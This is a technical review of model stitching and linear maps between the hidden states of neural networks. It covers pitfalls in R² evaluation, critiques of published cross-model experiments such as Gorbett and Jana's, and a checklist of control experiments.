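R² = 1 − Σ‖x_iW + b − y_i‖² / Σ‖y_i − ȳ‖²

A perfect map has an R² of 1, and always predicting the mean gives 0. R² must be measured on pairs that were not used for fitting. With a source width of 4,096 and 12,800 independent pairs, even a map fitted to shuffled data has an average R² of 0.32 on the fitting pairs, as calculated earlier. On new pairs, the same map would score about −0.47, by the formula of Belkin and colleagues.

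Csiszárik and colleagues compute R² without subtracting the mean. Their formula divides the squared error by the total squared size of the target states, which matches the mean-subtracted R² only if those states are centred. Suppose the mean state has a length of 10 and the states vary around it with a total variance of 1. Always predicting the mean would then score 1 − 1/101, or about 0.99. Cosine similarity has the same problem, since a typical state would have a cosine of about 0.995 with the mean.

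A few coordinates with large variance can dominate R² even after centring. Suppose one target coordinate has a variance of 10,000 and 1,000 others each have a variance of 1. A map that predicts the first perfectly and the others not at all has an R² of 10,000/11,000, or about 0.91. If we leave out the first coordinate, R² drops to zero. Massive activations can cause this problem in real models.

It is therefore worth computing R² for separate directions as well. For a direction p in the target space, such as a probe, and predictions ŷ_i, the formula is

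R²_p = 1 − Σ((ŷ_i − y_i)·p)² / Σ((y_i − ȳ)·p)²

This is most useful on texts about the concept we want to transfer. Sadeghi and Becker's maps predicted much less of the variance on such texts than on neutral ones. But even on texts about truthfulness, most of the variance probably comes from topic and wording. R²_p measures how well the map predicts the part that the probe uses.

### Why a small error can still matter

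Even a detailed set of R² values leaves out how the target's later layers use the state. Let g be the computation that those layers perform, and let e be a small error in the state y. Then

g(y + e) ≈ g(y) + eJ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the state. Least squares minimises the squared length of e, but the output changes by eJ. That change can be large for a short error and almost zero for a long one.

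For example, suppose the target state has two coordinates. The first has a variance of 10,000 and no effect on the output, and the second is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A map that predicts the first perfectly and always gives 0 for the second has an R² of 0.9999, but the target can't distinguish cats from dogs. Another map that is off by 10 on the first coordinate and exact on the second has a lower R² of 0.99, but it lets the target classify every input correctly.

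Giving more weight to the target directions that matter does not change the plain least-squares map, and neither does rescaling the target coordinates. Minimising ‖(XW − Y)J‖² for a fixed, invertible weight matrix J is the same as regressing YJ on X. The best WJ is X⁺YJ, so W is still X⁺Y. Weights can change the fitted map only if they differ between inputs, or if we also restrict the map with a rank limit or a penalty.

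Csiszárik and colleagues tried weighting the least-squares errors differently for each input. Weighting each coordinate's error by how strongly the network's output depended on that coordinate for a given image gave no consistent gain. Giving more weight to large activations helped substantially in a small ten-layer network. They suggest that large activations need a more accurate match than small ones.

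A second difficulty is that least squares predicts averages. If the target state differs between a cat and a dog but the source state doesn't, the best prediction in squared error lies between the two target states. The target model may never produce such a state, and its later layers may handle it badly.

### Least squares against a map trained on the task

In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues found that least-squares maps often worked but failed at several layers where a map trained on the second network's outputs succeeded. The failures therefore came from the least-squares objective, not from a limit on what a matrix can do.

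They also tracked R² while training one map, starting from the least-squares solution. R² fell as the joined network's outputs improved. Least squares already gives the highest possible R² on the fitting data, so R² had to fall there, but the experiment shows that improving the outputs required moving away from the best fit.

Their results for a larger network, Inception V1, look better than they are because guessing already scores well on the task. The task was to label 40 attributes of celebrity photographs. They joined the early layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to the later layers of a network trained on faces. Always guessing the more common answer for each attribute would reach 87.6% of the second network's accuracy. At one of the harder layers, the least-squares map reached 93.5% and the trained map reached 98.4%. Above the guessing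 baseline, the least-squares map kept 47% of the accuracy and the trained map kept 87%.

Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, found that errors can grow after the join in large vision models too. They used a small two-layer network as the map. When they trained it to match the target's states at the join, the error there was only about 0.001, but the error in the target's final states was much larger, especially for early joins. These two errors aren't directly comparable, because states at different layers may differ in scale. Comparing two maps at the same layers avoids this problem. Training the map to match the final states instead gave about the same error at the join but a much smaller one at the end, so two maps with similar errors at the join can differ a lot in their effect on the target.

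In the case with reported figures, a join after layer 2 of 24, matching the final states improved accuracy modestly, to 51.4% on a satellite-image task from 49.4% for matching at the join. Training on the task labels alone reached only 25.1%, probably because the training signal had to pass back through 22 frozen layers. So the failure of a map trained on task labels doesn't prove that two models are incompatible either.

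### Joined models that work for the wrong reasons

Later work shows that a map trained on the task is too easy a test of whether two models are alike, even if it gives better accuracy. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reported unexpectedly high accuracy from joined networks, even when a late layer of one fed a much earlier layer of the other.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained ten convolutional networks and ten small vision transformers on the same images. They then checked a minimal requirement, that each layer should match itself better than it matches any other layer in the same network. Least-squares maps always met this requirement. Maps trained on the task met it for only 64% of layers in the convolutional networks and 24% in the transformers, even though their training started from the least-squares solution.

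They then trained detectors to tell the mapped states from states that the network normally produces. States from the task-trained maps were mostly easy to detect, and the detectors often separated them perfectly. These maps apparently produced unusual states that happen to trigger the right answer. When a least-squares map gave high accuracy, the detectors could not tell its states from normal ones.

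This is a good reason to prefer least squares for comparing models, but least squares didn't pass every check. When a least-squares map joined two separately trained networks, the layer that gave the highest accuracy was the corresponding one 66% of the time for convolutional networks but only 12% of the time for transformers, where guessing would give 8%. Language models are transformers, so we shouldn't rely on the accuracy of the joined network to find matching layers in them.

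Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, joined models that had nothing relevant in common. They fed the states of a model that classified plain patches of colour into a model trained on grey handwritten digits, and trained the joining layer to assign each colour to a digit. The joined model was 100% accurate, compared with 99% for the digit model on its own task. They also replaced the first model with random noise, grouped into one cluster per class. When they fed this noise into an ImageNet classifier at its third block or later, the classifier gave the "right" class at least 97% of the time, compared with 76% on real photographs.

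Smith and colleagues attribute this to clustering. If the states of each class form a tight group, a simple layer can move each group to where the second model represents that class. Adding more noise made the groups overlap and lowered the accuracy.

The joining layers were trained on labels, but the same explanation applies to least squares. If the source has k clusters with linearly independent centres, a matrix can send those centres to any k points in the target space. This may be why the refusal maps fitted on harmful and harmless prompts worked. Shuffling within each class, as suggested earlier, would show whether it is.

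Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. They start from random noise and adjust it until the first model gives it almost the same hidden state as a real photograph. They then train the joining layer on these artificial images, using the second model's response to each one, and test the joined network on real photographs. If the second model relies on other features of the image, it will respond differently to the artificial version, and the joined network will do badly. This test revealed differences between networks that had appeared similar under ordinary stitching.

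Making such inputs for language models would be harder because text is discrete. A simpler approach is to write test texts that contain one cue without another that usually accompanies it, like the English sentence full of accented names in the earlier example.

### One model's states through another's output head

In the most direct behavioural test of a map between final hidden states, Gorbett and Jana fed one model's mapped states into another model's output head. The table shows accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

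| Source of the states | Own head | Qwen2.5-7B head | Llama3-8B head | Llama3.2-1B head | Gemma3-270M head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | – | 68% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama3-8B | 58% | 48% | – | 58% | 49% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 42% | 28% | 36% | – | – |
| Gemma3-270M | 22% | 21% | 20% | – | – |

Gorbett and Jana report that mapping from a strong model to a weak one works much better than the reverse, and they conclude that the source's abilities are the limiting factor. Part of this is true by construction, since the hybrid runs all of the source's layers and none of the target's. We should therefore compare each hybrid with its source. Measured above chance, Qwen kept at least 96% of its accuracy through every head, Llama3-8B kept 70 to 100%, and Llama3.2-1B kept 65% through one head and 18% through another. Some asymmetry remains, but with 100 questions each figure has a standard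 error of about 5 percentage points, and Gemma can't be compared this way because its own accuracy was no better than chance.

Choosing a letter on a multiple-choice question is also much easier than writing an answer. Two language models rated replies to open-ended instructions from 1 to 10. The better hybrids scored 3.9 to 4.7, while large models on their own scored 6.5 to 7.1. The hybrid of Llama3.2-1B with the Llama3-8B head scored only 1.8, although it had kept most of its multiple-choice accuracy.

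The correlation between tokenizer agreement and text quality mentioned earlier (r = 0.898, across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters) is less informative than it looks. The 18 pairs in the appendix in which both models have at least 2 billion parameters fall into two separate groups, with eleven scoring 3.9 or more for text quality and seven scoring below 2. Within the group of eleven, the correlation is only about 0.4. Six of the seven low-scoring pairs have a Gemma model or Mistral-7B as the target, so something else about those models could explain the low scores.

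In the seventh failure, Qwen2.5-14B scored 1.9 through Mistral-Nemo's head, while Mistral-Nemo scored 4.1 through Qwen's head. The tokenizer overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference. The asymmetry between strong and weak sources can't explain it either, because Qwen is the larger model and it failed as the source.

Gorbett and Jana also tested text classifiers, and claim that the maps preserve a classifier's confidence as well as its decisions. They scored whether the classifier was less confident on texts from an unrelated dataset, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a question-type classifier built on OpenAI's embeddings, the score without any map is 0.74 in one row of their results and 0.95 in another. This baseline doesn't involve the source model, so the two values should agree. The score is therefore too unstable to establish that the maps preserve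 confidence.

The classifier tests include a useful practical comparison with what we could achieve without the map. On question types, the maps fitted on generic text did between 1 point worse and 6 points better than a new classifier trained on 64 labelled examples. With 128 task examples added to the fit, the maps beat a classifier trained on those 128 examples by only 1 to 5 points. Their lead was larger on encyclopaedia categories, at 3 to 16 points.

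### The zero accuracy at middle layers

Gorbett and Jana mapped hidden states between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the models. At all three depths, the hybrids answered none of the 100 questions correctly in either direction. They report that the maps fitted the training pairs to machine precision and still failed, and conclude that models are linearly compatible only in the last one or two layers, but neither claim follows from the experiment.

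The claim of a perfect fit is based on a "ridge residual" of about 10⁻¹². The map was fitted to about 1.55 million token pairs with only about 4,000 weights per target coordinate, so an exact fit would require the target state to be an exact affine function of the source state. We wouldn't expect that from two separately trained models, and it is impossible wherever the pairing matches one source token to two target tokens with different states. An appendix also reports a training loss of 1.4 to 1.5 for the final-layer map from an OLMo model to Llama3-8B.

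The figure of 10⁻¹² probably measures how accurately the computer solved the equations for W. For ridge regression, that residual is

(XᵀX + λI)W − XᵀY

which is zero at the solution however badly the map fits. The worked example near the beginning shows the difference. Its least-squares map misses the third target state by a distance of 1, yet XᵀXW − XᵀY is exactly zero. Shuffled pairs would also give a residual of zero. The paper itself cites the number to rule out poor "solver quality", which fits this reading. Without a held-out R² for the middle layers, we don't know how well those maps fitted.

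The more serious problem is that the mapped states went straight to the target model's output head. A state mapped to Llama's layer 16 skipped the remaining 16 layers, so even a perfect map would have given the head only Llama's own layer-16 state. The experiment lacked a control that applied Llama's head to Llama's own middle-layer states.

Researchers call this direct use of the output head on earlier layers the logit lens, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes its failure on early layers as well established. *LayerSkip* (2024) measured Llama 2's accuracy when the model stops halfway through its layers and applies its output head directly. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 25.1% to 0% on a test with open-ended questions, while the 13B model's fell only from 55.2% to 49.2% on a hard multiple-choice test.

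Gorbett and Jana's test also used multiple-choice questions, but its scoring makes it more like the open-ended test. Multiple-choice tests often compare only the model's scores for the four letters, so even a useless state gets about 25%. Gorbett and Jana instead let the hybrid generate text and waited for a letter. The hybrids produced fragments of rare words instead of letters, so they scored 0%, well below guessing. The second figure therefore does not necessarily mean that Llama's own middle states would have passed this test.

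*SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) provides further evidence from models close to those Gorbett and Jana used. It decodes middle states using one extra token. Its accuracy was 14.8 percentage points higher than the logit lens's at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and 39.6 points higher at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the same two depths Gorbett and Jana used. The middle states evidently contain information about the answer that the output head can't extract directly.

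A likely reason is that models store information differently at different depths. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the covariance of the hidden states drifts from layer to layer and often changes sharply at the final one. Applying a fitted affine map to each layer's states before the output head made the predictions much better. The sharp final change might also explain why the map from Llama to Qwen failed one block before the end, while the map from Qwen to Llama still worked. Qwen's last block may transform its states more than Llama's does, and applying Qwen's head to its own states from that layer would test this.

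Studies that keep the target's remaining layers contradict the general claim that middle layers are not linearly compatible. Chen and colleagues joined two GPT-2 models at middle depth with little loss, Sadeghi and Becker steered across three model families less than halfway through, and even plain rotations carried word vectors between families at middle layers. However, none of these studies used exactly Gorbett and Jana's pair, and Chen and colleagues had the advantage of models from one family with a shared tokenizer.

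We could settle the question for Qwen and Llama by passing the mapped states through Llama's remaining layers. Those layers combine information from all earlier tokens, so we would need a mapped state for every Llama token, including those that end in the middle of a Qwen token. It would be simpler to map Qwen's middle states directly to Llama's final states and then apply Llama's output head. This would show how much of the answer a linear map can extract from Qwen's middle layers, but it wouldn't test whether the two models' middle layers correspond.

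### A checklist of controls

For a stitched model, a useful summary is the share of the target's performance that the map recovers:

(L_mean − L_map) / (L_mean − L_own)

Each L is the next-token loss when the target's later layers receive the mean state, the mapped state or the target's own state. A map scores 0 if its loss is the same as with the mean state, and 1 if its loss is the same as with the target's own state.

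Reversing the sign of a steering vector also helps, because a push that merely disrupts the model should not produce opposite effects in the two directions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) used this check on emotion vectors computed from text and transferred with maps fitted on images. The mapped vectors steered the receiving models selectively with both signs, while the same vectors had little selective effect without a map. The mapped vectors' cosine with the receiving models' own vectors was only 0.18 to 0.29, so a low cosine alone was no reason to reject the map, as with the sentiment vectors mapped into Gemma.

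*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* includes most of the following controls in a single study:

| Control | How to run it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | Refit with each source state paired to a target state from another text, and also shuffle within each class | The fit succeeds without a real correspondence, or needs only the class labels |
| Mean-only prediction | Replace every mapped state with the mean target state | A high score comes from the average state |
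| Random directions | Send random source vectors through the map and add random vectors in the target, all with the same length as the mapped vector | Almost any push changes the behaviour |
| The target's own vector or state | Put it through exactly the same test, at the same strength | Even a perfect map would fail, or there is no effect to transfer |
| New text | Hold out whole texts, and include the kind of text where the map will be used | The map works only on text similar to the fitting data |
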